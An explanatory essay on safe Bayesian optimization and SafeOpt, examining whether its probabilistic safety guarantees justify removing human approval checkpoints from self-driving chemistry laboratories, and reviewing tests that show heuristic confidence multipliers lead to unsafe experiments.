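# Safe Bayesian Optimization as Grounds for Running Chemistry Experiments Without Human Approval

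## Automated experiment selection, human checkpoints and safety constraints

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a process by experiment when some settings are dangerous. Software picks the settings one trial at a time, updates a statistical model with each result, and tries only settings that are safe with a stated probability according to the model. Automated equipment can run chemical reactions day and night, but people still approve or watch much of what it does. A mathematical guarantee of safety might make some of that supervision unnecessary.

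A self-driving laboratory combines automated apparatus with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. This feedback makes the laboratory self-driving. Even an elaborate robot is ordinary laboratory automation if it works through a fixed list of reactions. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design of self-driving laboratories to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery.

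The cycle has four steps: propose, run, measure, update. In the flow reactor of *Autonomous optimisation of biocatalytic reactions*, pumps push reagents through a heated bed of enzyme, and a valve diverts a little of the product stream to a liquid chromatograph, which separates the mixture. One program controls the pumps, heater and valve and calculates the amount of product from the chromatograph's output. An optimization algorithm uses the result to propose new values for temperature, concentration and the other settings, and the cycle starts again. Larger laboratories add a check before the run. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe a software layer that confirms that the instruments and reagents are available, the calibration is valid and no hardware interlock (a switch that blocks operation in a dangerous state) is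 engaged.

### How the software picks an experiment

Bayesian optimization chooses each experiment with a statistical model of the results so far, to reach a good setting in few trials. In *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling for the Industrial Synthesis*, Molins, Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied it to a palladium-catalysed reaction that makes an intermediate for blood-pressure drugs. They pumped the reagents through a 1 mL tube in a heated bath and varied six settings: temperature, the time the mixture spends in the tube, and the amounts of one reagent, catalyst, ligand and solvent. Testing every combination of five levels per setting would take 15,625 experiments. With fewer than 40, the team raised productivity to as much as four times its initial level and cut the cost per gram by around 30%. The experiments were chosen the same way as in a self-driving laboratory,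 but people ran the reactions and analysed the samples.

The model is generally a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried setting. Write x for a setting, f(x) for the true response there (the yield, say) and D for the data so far. The Gaussian process then gives

f(x) | D ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x))

Given the data, the response at x follows a bell curve. Its centre μ(x), the posterior mean, is the model's best estimate, and its width σ(x), the posterior standard deviation, is the model's uncertainty. Both depend on a kernel, a formula for how similar the responses at two settings should be. The usual kernels assume that nearby settings give similar results, and a length scale sets how close two settings must be to count as nearby. σ(x) is therefore small near a past experiment and large far from all of them.

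An acquisition function uses these two numbers to score every candidate setting, and the software runs the one with the highest score. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. Suppose a reaction has reached a yield of 70% and two candidates remain. At 60 °C, close to earlier runs, the model predicts 72% with a standard deviation of 1 point. At 85 °C, where nobody has run the reaction, it predicts 66% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected improvement is 2.0 points at 60 °C and 2.3 at 85 °C. The software therefore chooses 85 °C despite the lower predicted yield, because the larger standard deviation makes a much better result more likely.

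Bayesian optimization needs fewer experiments because it explores uncertain conditions, but this exploration also creates a safety problem. Without constraints, the algorithm will sometimes have the equipment run reactions under the conditions with the least data, without accounting for how much heat they might release.

### Safe optimization and constrained optimization

Some limits can be enforced without statistics. If a heater must never go above 70 °C, the programmer can delete every hotter setting from the search, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend handling known limits this way before optimization starts. Limits are harder to enforce on quantities that depend on the settings in a way nobody knows in advance. For example, a reaction that gives off heat may raise the peak temperature inside the vessel well above the bath temperature, by an amount that chemists can learn only by running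 the experiment.

A quantity of this kind is a constraint function: something measurable, such as peak temperature, that must stay on the right side of a limit. The limit is the safety threshold. A second Gaussian process can model the constraint function, and the chance that a setting respects the threshold h is then

Φ((h − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where μ and σ now refer to peak temperature and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. With a threshold of 110 °C, the two candidates might compare as follows.

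| | 60 °C setting | 85 °C setting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement in yield | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Predicted peak temperature | 68 ± 2 °C | 102 ± 5 °C |
| Chance of staying below 110 °C | over 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Improvement multiplied by that chance | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Prediction plus three standard deviations | 74 °C | 117 °C |

How the software uses these numbers depends on when the limit has to hold. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of optimization on this basis. In constrained optimization, only the final answer must satisfy the constraints, and experiments along the way may violate them. A standard method multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of staying within the limit. The 85 °C setting still scores higher this way, 2.2 to 2.0, so the equipment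 runs an experiment with about a one-in-18 chance of breaking the limit. This is sensible where a violation means a spoiled sample, since the failure also helps to locate the boundary.

In safe optimization, every experiment must satisfy the constraints with a stated probability. For example, a rule might require the prediction plus three standard deviations to stay below the threshold. This rule excludes the 85 °C setting, whose upper estimate is 117 °C, so the software runs the cooler one. If experiments at 65 and 75 °C later reduced the standard deviation at 85 °C from 5 degrees to 2, the upper estimate would fall to 108 °C and the setting would pass. The settings that currently pass form the safe set, which may differ from the settings that are actually safe. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, applies this principle by trying only inputs it can certify as safe.

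An intermediate option is to require a minimum chance of success for each experiment. Wakabayashi and Otsuka prefer this to the multiplying recipe when a bad experiment would be unsafe or hard to recover from. However, the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of experiments. If 40 independent experiments each have a 95% chance of respecting the limit, the chance that all 40 do so is only 13%. The safety guarantee that matters here is therefore the one that covers a whole campaign, meaning a complete optimization run from first setting to final answer.

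### Where people come in

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve, or can stop, what the system does next. Claims about autonomy often treat several checkpoints as one. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) reviews a classification that distinguishes setting the range of possible experiments from picking individual experiments within it. Computers start picking experiments at fairly modest levels of autonomy, but people set the range at every level except the highest, which no laboratory had reached when the review was written. Questions of safety require distinguishing four checkpoints.

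Before a campaign, someone approves the chemistry and its limits. Molins and colleagues chose the reagents and the six variables, and limited the temperature to 50–70 °C at the start. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) makes this approval a formal step in a laboratory run partly by an AI agent. An expert signs off the campaign's limits once, and the agent then needs no signature for each measurement.

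Approving each experiment is a separate task and much more laborious. In the framework of Stricker and colleagues, tested on a simulated cell culture, the software displays a set of candidate experiments with their predicted performance and uncertainty. An expert removes the unsuitable ones and picks a batch from the rest. The framework keeps a person in this role because some considerations, including safety, are hard to write into an algorithm. It also lets the expert state requirements and leave the final pick to an automatic rule, so a laboratory could adopt the framework and drop the checkpoint later.

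A person watching an experiment can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, such as a leak or an odd colour, and stop the run, but only while they are in the room or at a screen. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* requires formal safety cases and documented limits for unattended operation. The appropriate level of supervision also depends on whose equipment is at risk. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) treats full autonomy as a reasonable ambition for a chemistry laboratory that owns its apparatus, but as an unacceptable operational risk at a national facility with many users.

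At the last checkpoint, which is easy to overlook, someone reviews the results before a variable's range is widened. When the algorithm of Molins and colleagues kept a variable at the edge of its range over repeated rounds, the team widened the range because the best setting might lie outside it. This is good practice for finding an optimum, but it also changes the limits that somebody approved at the outset.

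All four slow the work, and approving each experiment slows it most. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that a self-driving laboratory may need about as many experiments as a manual campaign and still finish far sooner, because it works unattended. A laboratory that waits for approval before every run loses much of that advantage.

### The argument for removing checkpoints

A chemist who approves a proposed experiment is asking, among other things, whether it will break a safety limit. Safe optimization answers the same question before every run, with a probability attached and without getting tired. If its answer is reliable enough, the chemist's approval adds nothing to safety and the laboratory can drop it, perhaps along with the watching. For that conclusion to follow, five conditions must hold together:

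1. Some constraint function measures every serious hazard.
2. That function meets the smoothness and noise bounds that the algorithm assumes.
3. A safe seed exists: one or more settings known to be safe before the search begins.
4. The stated failure probability is tolerable given the worst outcome.
5. The equipment does what the algorithm certified.

The ten cases that test these conditions include the tuning of flying robots, a simulated reactor and an explosion at a chemical plant. How the method works already makes it fairly clear what each condition requires in practice.

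The first requirement is to measure each hazard, because a limit on peak temperature does not protect against a toxic gas. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to multiple constraint functions, so safe optimization can handle several limits at once, but someone has to identify each hazard and fit a sensor for it. Molins and colleagues encountered a mild example of an unmeasured problem. Their search started with a minimum of 5 solvent volumes (mL of solvent per gram of the limiting reagent), and at 3 volumes, below that starting range, sodium bromide came out of solution. Solids can block a tube less than a millimetre wide, but the algorithm was tracking cost and productivity, which would not directly show that a solid was forming.

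The algorithm can draw conclusions about untried settings only because of the smoothness bound. If the constraint function can jump between two neighbouring settings, safe results at one are weak evidence that the other is safe. Standard kernels assume the same degree of smoothness everywhere, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that the model may underestimate uncertainty near abrupt changes, such as the threshold at which a material degrades. In the Suzuki coupling, for example, yield fell sharply when there was far more ligand than catalyst and the temperature was too low. An unexpected drop in yield wastes an experiment, but an unexpected jump in peak temperature could mean that the safe set includes a dangerous setting. The usual model also assumes equal noise at all settings, although temperature control may be less steady at high heat.

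The safe seed, the first setting known to be safe, may be the easiest condition to meet for an established process, but for a new reaction it has to come from evidence outside the algorithm. The usual way of starting a campaign does not supply one. Molins and colleagues began with 16 experiments at combinations of high and low values, which sends the equipment to the corners of the range before any model exists. The quality of the seed also determines how far the search can go. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of mobile networks, notes that a poor initial set combined with cautious settings can leave the algorithm stuck at the best answer it can reach by safe steps, possibly with a much better one out of reach.

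The failure probability is the stated chance that a whole campaign includes at least one unsafe experiment, provided the assumptions hold. At 5%, a laboratory that ran 20 campaigns a year could expect up to one of them to include a violation, which would still be consistent with the guarantee. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of crossing the safety threshold, which could be a ruined sample or a ruptured vessel. The formula does not account for this difference, so no theorem can establish whether a failure probability is tolerable. Wakabayashi and Otsuka leave the required probability for the user to set.

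Finally, the algorithm certifies only an experiment's settings, while the danger depends on what the equipment does. A heater's set point can differ substantially from the temperature at the sample, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka add that the gap may change as the calibration drifts. Equipment failure is worse. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) lists unintended robot motion, spills and damage to the laboratory among its possible results, and any of these can happen even when the experiment's settings are safe.

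## SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm that tries only inputs it can certify as safe

Physicians who treat spinal cord injuries with implanted electrodes face much the same problem as a chemist with an unfamiliar reaction. They have many stimulation patterns to choose from, some of which hurt, and they can only learn which ones help a given patient by trying them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems of this kind. The algorithm starts from a seed of settings known to be safe and works outwards to similar ones. It uses the results so far, along with assumptions about smoothness and noise, to certify that each new setting is safe.

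In the 2015 version, one function f is both the goal and the constraint. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest f, and f must not fall below the safety threshold h at any setting it tries. An upper limit on peak temperature must therefore be restated as a lower limit. To do this, f is defined as the thermal margin, the number of kelvin by which the peak temperature is below its limit, and h is set to 0.

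### What the user supplies

Before the first experiment, SafeOpt needs five inputs:

- a finite list D of candidate settings
- a Gaussian process to start from, with its kernel and noise level
- a Lipschitz constant L
- a safe seed S₀
- the safety threshold h

SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidates because it checks them one by one. This is easy for a single temperature in half-degree steps. But the Suzuki coupling that Molins and colleagues optimized had six variables, and 50 levels of each would make 15.6 billion candidates. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) counts the need for a discrete list among the method's main practical problems.

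The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of settings x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two settings. If f is the thermal margin and x is the bath temperature, L = 2 means that a change of one degree in the bath never changes the margin by more than 2 K. With several variables, someone also has to define the distance, for example by deciding how many minutes of reaction time count as much as one degree.

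A chemist may be able to argue for a value of L from the physics of the reaction. Measuring L beforehand is harder because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the experiments needed to estimate it must already be safe.

### From a lower bound to a safe set

Each round begins with confidence intervals. For every setting, SafeOpt takes the Gaussian process's prediction μ(x) and goes up and down by a multiple of its standard deviation σ(x):

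μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

Here √β is the confidence multiplier, though in some later papers β itself stands for the multiplier. The algorithm then keeps only the part of this interval that lies within the intervals from all earlier rounds. The ends of what remains are the lower bound ℓ(x) and the upper bound u(x), so ℓ(x) never decreases and u(x) never increases as results come in.

SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

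ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

If the interval at x is correct, f(x) is at least ℓ(x), and f can drop by at most L times the distance from x to x′. Therefore f(x′) is at least h.

Suppose the safe seed is a bath temperature of 40 °C and L is 2. Repeated runs at 40 °C give a lower bound of 30 K on the thermal margin. The margin cannot reach zero within 15 degrees, so SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 55 °C, although the equipment has never run above 40 °C. A run at 55 °C then gives a lower bound of 12 K, which certifies settings up to 61 °C. A lower bound of 5 K at 61 °C extends the safe set to 63.5 °C.

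The steps shrink from 15 degrees to 6 and then to 2.5 because less margin remains each time. These numbers are consistent with a true margin that falls by 1.2 K per degree and reaches zero at 65 °C. SafeOpt approaches such a limit in smaller and smaller steps, which is a disadvantage when the best operating point lies on the limit, as it does in the simulated Williams–Otto reactor.

The choice of L strongly affects both speed and safety. With L = 4, the first step would end at 47.5 °C, and the search would be safe but slow. With L = 1, which is below the true rate of 1.2, the first step would certify settings up to 70 °C, five degrees past the point where the margin reaches zero.

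The safe set never shrinks, because a setting's lower bound cannot fall once the setting has passed. This is harmless as long as the intervals are correct. If they are wrong, SafeOpt has no step for withdrawing a certificate, whereas a chemist who sees a surprising temperature reading can rule out a whole region. The seed does not even have to pass, because SafeOpt sets its lower bound to h at the start, regardless of the first measurement there.

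A variant of the rule does not need the Lipschitz constant. It certifies a setting when its own lower bound is at or above h, the same kind of test as the "prediction plus three standard deviations" rule for peak temperature. Sui and colleagues showed that SafeOpt can use both tests together and keep a version of its guarantee, with a larger bound on the number of experiments. They added that the intervals alone can suffice in practice. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) recommends this variant when an accurate Lipschitz constant is hard to obtain. The variant removes one assumption and makes safety depend entirely on the width of the intervals.

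### Choosing the next experiment

The safe set determines what the equipment may run, and SafeOpt still has to pick one setting from it. It considers two groups.

Potential maximizers are safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. A setting belongs to this group if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If its upper bound is lower than that, another safe setting is certainly better.

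Potential expanders are safe settings where a good result would enlarge the safe set. To find them, the algorithm replaces ℓ(x) with the upper bound u(x) in the certification rule and counts how many new settings would pass. Any safe setting with a count above zero is a potential expander. Using the upper bound here carries no risk, since the potential expander is already in the safe set.

From the two groups together, SafeOpt runs the setting with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x), where it has the most to learn.

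With the thermal margin as its only function, this procedure would be of little use, because the margin is probably largest in a cold bath where hardly any product forms. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* solves this by using separate functions for the goal and each constraint. Yield then determines which settings are potential maximizers, and the thermal margin determines which are safe and which are expanders. After the repeated runs at 40 °C, the intervals might look like this.

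| Bath temperature | Yield | Thermal margin | Limit of the safe set if the margin equals its upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 49 to 51% | 30 to 32 K | 56 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 to 64% | 8 to 34 K | 67 °C |
| 55 °C | 38 to 70% | −5 to 38 K | 74 °C |

All three settings are potential maximizers, since the highest lower bound on yield is 49% and every upper bound exceeds it. All three are also expanders, because the safe set ends at 55 °C. SafeOpt runs 55 °C, which has the widest interval for both quantities. The model's interval there includes negative margins, so the setting is in the safe set only because of the Lipschitz rule. The variant without a Lipschitz constant would have excluded it.

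Suppose the run at 55 °C narrows the yield to between 57 and 61% and raises the lower bound on the margin to 12 K. The safe set now extends to 61 °C. The 40 °C setting drops out of both groups because its yield is at most 51% and, even if its margin were at its upper bound, SafeOpt could not certify any new settings as safe. SafeOpt therefore stops running experiments at 40 °C.

Comparing widths is a weakness when yield and temperature are in different units, because 32 percentage points and 43 K are not really comparable. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues avoided the problem with StageOpt, an algorithm that first runs only expanders until the safe set stops growing, and then looks for the best setting inside it.

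### The region that can be reached from the seed

SafeOpt does not promise to find the best safe setting. It promises to come close to the best one that can be reached from the seed by certified steps. Sui and colleagues defined this region by asking what a cautious experimenter could certify who knew f at every setting in a set S, but only to within an error ε:

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h

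Applying the rule once gives the settings reachable in one step, and applying it again to the enlarged set gives those reachable in two. Repeating this until no new settings appear gives the reachable set. The highest value of f in this set, written f*_ε, is the standard that SafeOpt has to meet.

In the thermal example, suppose the margin is 30 K at 40 °C and falls by 1.2 K per degree, the candidates are half a degree apart, and ε is 1 K. The reachable set then ends at 63.5 °C. The settings at 64 and 64.5 °C are also safe, but SafeOpt cannot certify them. The margin at 63.5 °C is 1.8 K, of which 1 K may be error, and the remaining 0.8 K is less than the 1 K by which the margin could fall over a half-degree step at 2 K per degree.

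Losing one degree may not matter much, but the loss can be far larger if the safe settings form separate regions. If the margin ran out at 65 °C but became positive again above 80 °C, SafeOpt would never find the hotter region, even if the best yield were there, because every chain of certified steps would have to pass through unsafe settings. A seed in the wrong region therefore limits the whole campaign, and robot experiments show how much the choice of seed matters. No other method could do better with the same information, because knowing only L and the value of f to within ε gives no grounds for calling any setting outside the reachable set safe.

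### The RKHS norm and the confidence multiplier

Everything so far depends on the intervals containing the true function. To make them wide enough, SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a collection of functions built from the kernel.

A kernel k(x, xᵢ) with one setting xᵢ held fixed is itself a function of x, usually a smooth bump centred at xᵢ. Adding bumps with different centres and weights gives more complicated functions:

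f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The RKHS contains these sums and their limits. The square of the norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The norm is larger for functions that are taller or change more sharply. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, is bell-shaped. If it is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, a function that equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another can have a norm as small as 1.4 when the settings are many length scales apart. The norm must be at least 4.1 when they are half a length scale apart, and at least 20 when they are a tenth of a length scale apart. If a reaction's peak temperature jumps within a narrow range of settings, the function describing that temperature therefore has a large norm, and a chemist would need to know this before running the reaction.

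On a finite list of settings, with the usual kernels, every function has a finite norm, but it is hard to know an upper bound on it. A Lipschitz constant at least has physical units, whereas the norm also depends on the kernel and length scale chosen for the model. According to *PACSBO* (2024), too high a bound makes the search too cautious, and too low a bound may lead to unsafe experiments. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) is one of a few attempts to estimate the norm from data.

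The norm is useful because it controls the model's error at every setting at once. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the result that SafeOpt relies on. Their first step is the inequality

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · ‖f − μ‖

where the norm on the right uses the kernel as updated by the data so far. The error at x is therefore at most the standard deviation at x, which the software can compute, times a single number that is the same for all settings. Srinivas and colleagues then bounded that number. Only the measurement noise can push it up unpredictably, and they showed that an unlucky run of noise large enough to push it above √β has a probability of at most δ over the entire run.

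SafeOpt takes its multiplier from this proof. In round t,

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

B is an upper bound on the squared norm ‖f‖², and δ is the failure probability. γ_t is the maximum information gain, the most information about f that measurements at any t settings could give. The information from a particular set of t settings is ½ log det(I + K/σ²), where K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings and σ² is here the variance of the noise. A kernel that allows rougher functions has a larger γ_t, because each new measurement then adds more information beyond what the earlier ones gave.

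The constants in this formula are very large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation one tenth of the function's, and δ is 5%. By the 40th experiment, the multiplier √β is above 600 for any kernel scaled to k(x, x) = 1, even if B is set to zero, whereas the rule of thumb in the peak-temperature example used a multiplier of 3. The equipment would have to repeat a single setting more than 60,000 times to shrink the uncertainty there to the function's standard deviation, so a laboratory that followed the formula literally would never test a setting outside its seed.

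Mathematicians have since found much tighter multipliers. One that Fiedler and colleagues derive from a 2012 doctoral thesis adds the unsquared norm bound to a noise term computed from the settings already tried. In the same example, the noise term is between about 5 and 20. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), programmers have generally replaced the formula with a constant, usually 2. The theorem does not cover that substitution, and a group in Aachen later tested how often it leads to unsafe experiments.

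### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- f has Lipschitz constant L, and ‖f‖² ≤ B.
- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and never exceeds a fixed size.
- The seed contains at least one setting, and f(x) ≥ h at every setting in it.
- β_t follows the formula above.

Write x_t for the setting tried in round t, and x̂_t for the algorithm's current recommendation, which is the safe setting with the highest lower bound. Then for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the following two statements hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ:

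1. For all t ≥ 1, f(x_t) ≥ h.
2. For all t ≥ t*, f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε.

The number t* is the smallest positive integer that satisfies

t* / (β_t* · γ_t*) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings in the reachable set with no measurement error, and C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²) depends only on the noise.

The first statement, about safety, applies from the first experiment onwards. The second is about performance and has little practical meaning with the 2015 multiplier. For a reachable set of 50 settings, the noise level used above and an ε of the same size as the noise, t* is more than ten trillion experiments. SafeOpt may well find a good setting much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

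The safety statement covers all rounds jointly, so a δ of 5% limits the risk for the whole campaign, however long it lasts. The proof does this by showing that a violation can happen only if the true function leaves its confidence interval at some setting in some round.

Methods that control risk one step at a time must be stricter at each step to give the same protection. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues compared StageOpt with one such method, constrained expected improvement, over runs of 100 experiments with a total failure probability of 10%. To match that total, they allowed the stepwise method a risk of 0.1% per experiment, and it explored so cautiously that it missed the best setting.

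The probability in the theorem refers to random measurement errors. The function f is fixed, so whether a given reaction in a given vessel respects its limit at 60 °C is not random. If a laboratory could repeat the same campaign on the same reaction many times, with fresh errors each time, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would include an unsafe experiment. The guarantee holds for every function that meets the assumptions, including the least favourable one, so a δ of 0.05 does not mean that SafeOpt is safe for 95% of reactions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* explains that, in its version of the theorem, an adversary could choose the function, provided that its norm stays within the bound.

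The guarantee does not apply to a function that violates the assumptions. If the norm of the true thermal margin is larger than the bound B, the share of campaigns with a violation could be 6% or 100%, and δ does not limit it. Setting δ to one in a million protects a laboratory very well against unlucky noise, but not against a wrong B or L. Approval by a chemist was, at least in principle, a defence against a wrong B or L, because a chemist who knows that a reagent decomposes at 62 °C can object to a setting that the model classifies as safe.

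The assumption about noise can fail in a similar way. Random scatter in a thermometer's readings averages out to zero, but a constant error, such as always reading 5 K too low, does not. Repeating the measurement only narrows the model's uncertainty around the wrong value, and only calibration can reveal the error.

The theorem uses δ to bound only the chance of at least one violation in a campaign, not the number of violations or how far they go past the threshold. Violations may well come in groups, because SafeOpt uses each certified setting to certify the next, so one wrong lower bound can admit a whole range of unsafe settings.

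### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms in tests on artificial functions, film ratings and recordings from injured rats. GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues had analysed, runs the setting with the highest upper bound and ignores safety. Safe-UCB, a simple modification, runs the setting with the highest upper bound among those in the safe set.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 by 50 grid of settings. Each function had 100 random safe seeds, which made 10,000 starting points, and each algorithm ran 100 experiments from each starting point. The estimate of the Lipschitz constant came from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same process. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes passed over low-value settings at the edge of the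 safe set and got stuck. GP-UCB found better values than either, some of them outside the reachable region, but it tried a number of unsafe settings.

The 2015 paper reports that SafeOpt was very unlikely to try a value below the threshold. It shows this with histograms of the sampled values but does not count the runs with a violation, so a reader cannot compare the observed rate with δ. The test functions were also drawn from the model that SafeOpt assumes. This was deliberate, to check the theory where its assumptions hold, but the results therefore offer no evidence about functions that do not fit the model. It is also uncertain how closely the experiments followed the theorem. Fiedler and colleagues note that the paper does not give its precise settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used some rule of thumb in place of the theoretical multiplier.

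The second test treated a disliked film as the unsafe outcome. The data came from MovieLens, a public collection in which 943 people had rated some of 1,682 films from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues used one group of users to learn which films tend to appeal to the same people. For a new user, the algorithm recommended one film at a time from those the user had already rated, then received that rating. It was meant to avoid ratings below the overall average.

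One user's search began with *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB explored more widely, and its fourth recommendation fell below the threshold. Over runs of up to 300 recommendations, SafeOpt did make unsafe ones, but very rarely. This test is a little closer to practice than the first because the ratings came from real people rather than a Gaussian process.

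The third test is the closest to a physical hazard. Researchers had stimulated the spinal cords of injured rats through implanted electrodes and recorded muscle activity in the lower limbs. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the two poles. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to these data and ran the algorithms for 300 rounds, with a minimum muscle response as the safety threshold. GP-UCB quickly violated the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and the configurations they chose produced a clearly better average response.

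None of the three tests was a live, unsupervised trial. A mistake in the third produced a low number from existing data and could not hurt an animal. The recordings existed before SafeOpt chose anything, so the kernel could draw on hundreds of stimulations chosen without SafeOpt's safety rule. A laboratory starting on a new reaction would have no such data set. Sui and colleagues described the work as a step towards using learning algorithms "live" where safety is critical.

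Sui, Zhuang and colleagues then used StageOpt, which certifies settings in the same way, over ten weeks to choose electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. The algorithm selected no unsafe pattern in 564 trials, and after about 400 it was finding patterns that worked better than the physician's best choice. Physicians took part throughout and judged when the search had covered the whole safe region.

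This is good evidence that the method can work on a real person, but we can't infer much about the failure probability from it, because the 564 trials belong to a single campaign and δ is a rate per campaign. A method that failed in half of all campaigns would still have a 50% chance of completing one without a violation. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, an experimenter would need 59 campaigns in a row without a violation.

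## The Aachen tests of SafeOpt's smoothness and noise assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wrote in 2024 that they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid confidence multiplier. Programmers usually set the multiplier to 2, and some chose 3 or 4. The Aachen group ran simulated campaigns to see whether these choices lead to unsafe experiments, then proposed an algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), whose safety does not depend on the RKHS norm.

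### Constant multipliers

The 2015 formula was unusable in practice, and some later ones were still very cautious or awkward to compute. Two standard deviations on either side of the mean cover about 95% of a bell curve, which also makes a multiplier of 2 look reasonable. The 95% figure applies to one setting at a time and to functions drawn at random from the model, whereas SafeOpt needs intervals that are correct at every setting in every round for the laboratory's actual function.

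The first Aachen test checked the intervals alone. The group generated 100 artificial functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and produced 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements each from every function. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others, and someone with a single unknown function cannot tell which kind it is.

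A wrong interval does not always lead to an unsafe experiment, because the error may be on the cautious side or far from the threshold. The second test therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with everything except the multiplier set correctly or slightly cautiously. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of these runs.

The group then repeated the test with a valid multiplier. They call this version Real-β-SafeOpt. It is the original algorithm with the multiplier derived from the 2012 thesis:

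β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here β itself is the multiplier, and B is an upper bound on the unsquared norm. R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, and K is the kernel matrix for the settings tried so far. With δ at 1% and B at the true norm of 10, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe. When B was 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, a rate of 13.4%, which is more than 13 times the stated failure probability.

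Fiedler and colleagues first published these counts in a March 2024 preprint. They repeated them in the September 2024 journal version, adding that they had picked this function because it showed significant violations. Their results for 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, help show how typical these counts are.

| | Multiplier of 2 | Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
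|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs "not started" | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

Performance is the true value at the recommended setting, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum. The paper does not define "not started", but it most likely means that the run never certified any setting beyond its seed.

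The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 are the worst results among the 100 functions. Fiedler and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function and that so many runs rule out a fluke. This is a convincing case against the guarantee, since one clear exception is enough to disprove it. The average of 3.95% is a better estimate of how often a campaign with a multiplier of 2 goes wrong, although it comes from artificial functions of one variable.

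The results for B = 2.5 are more worrying than the average suggests. Across the test functions, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1%. But a laboratory optimizes one reaction at a time and may run many campaigns on it. If that reaction resembled the worst function, about one campaign in eight would be unsafe.

Violations also occurred when the group made the kernel's length scale four times too long, but the paper gives two contradictory rates for this test.

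Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously but do not enforce hard safety limits. Caution alone is a poor reason to stop asking a chemist for approval when violating a limit could rupture a vessel.

### Why nobody can supply the norm

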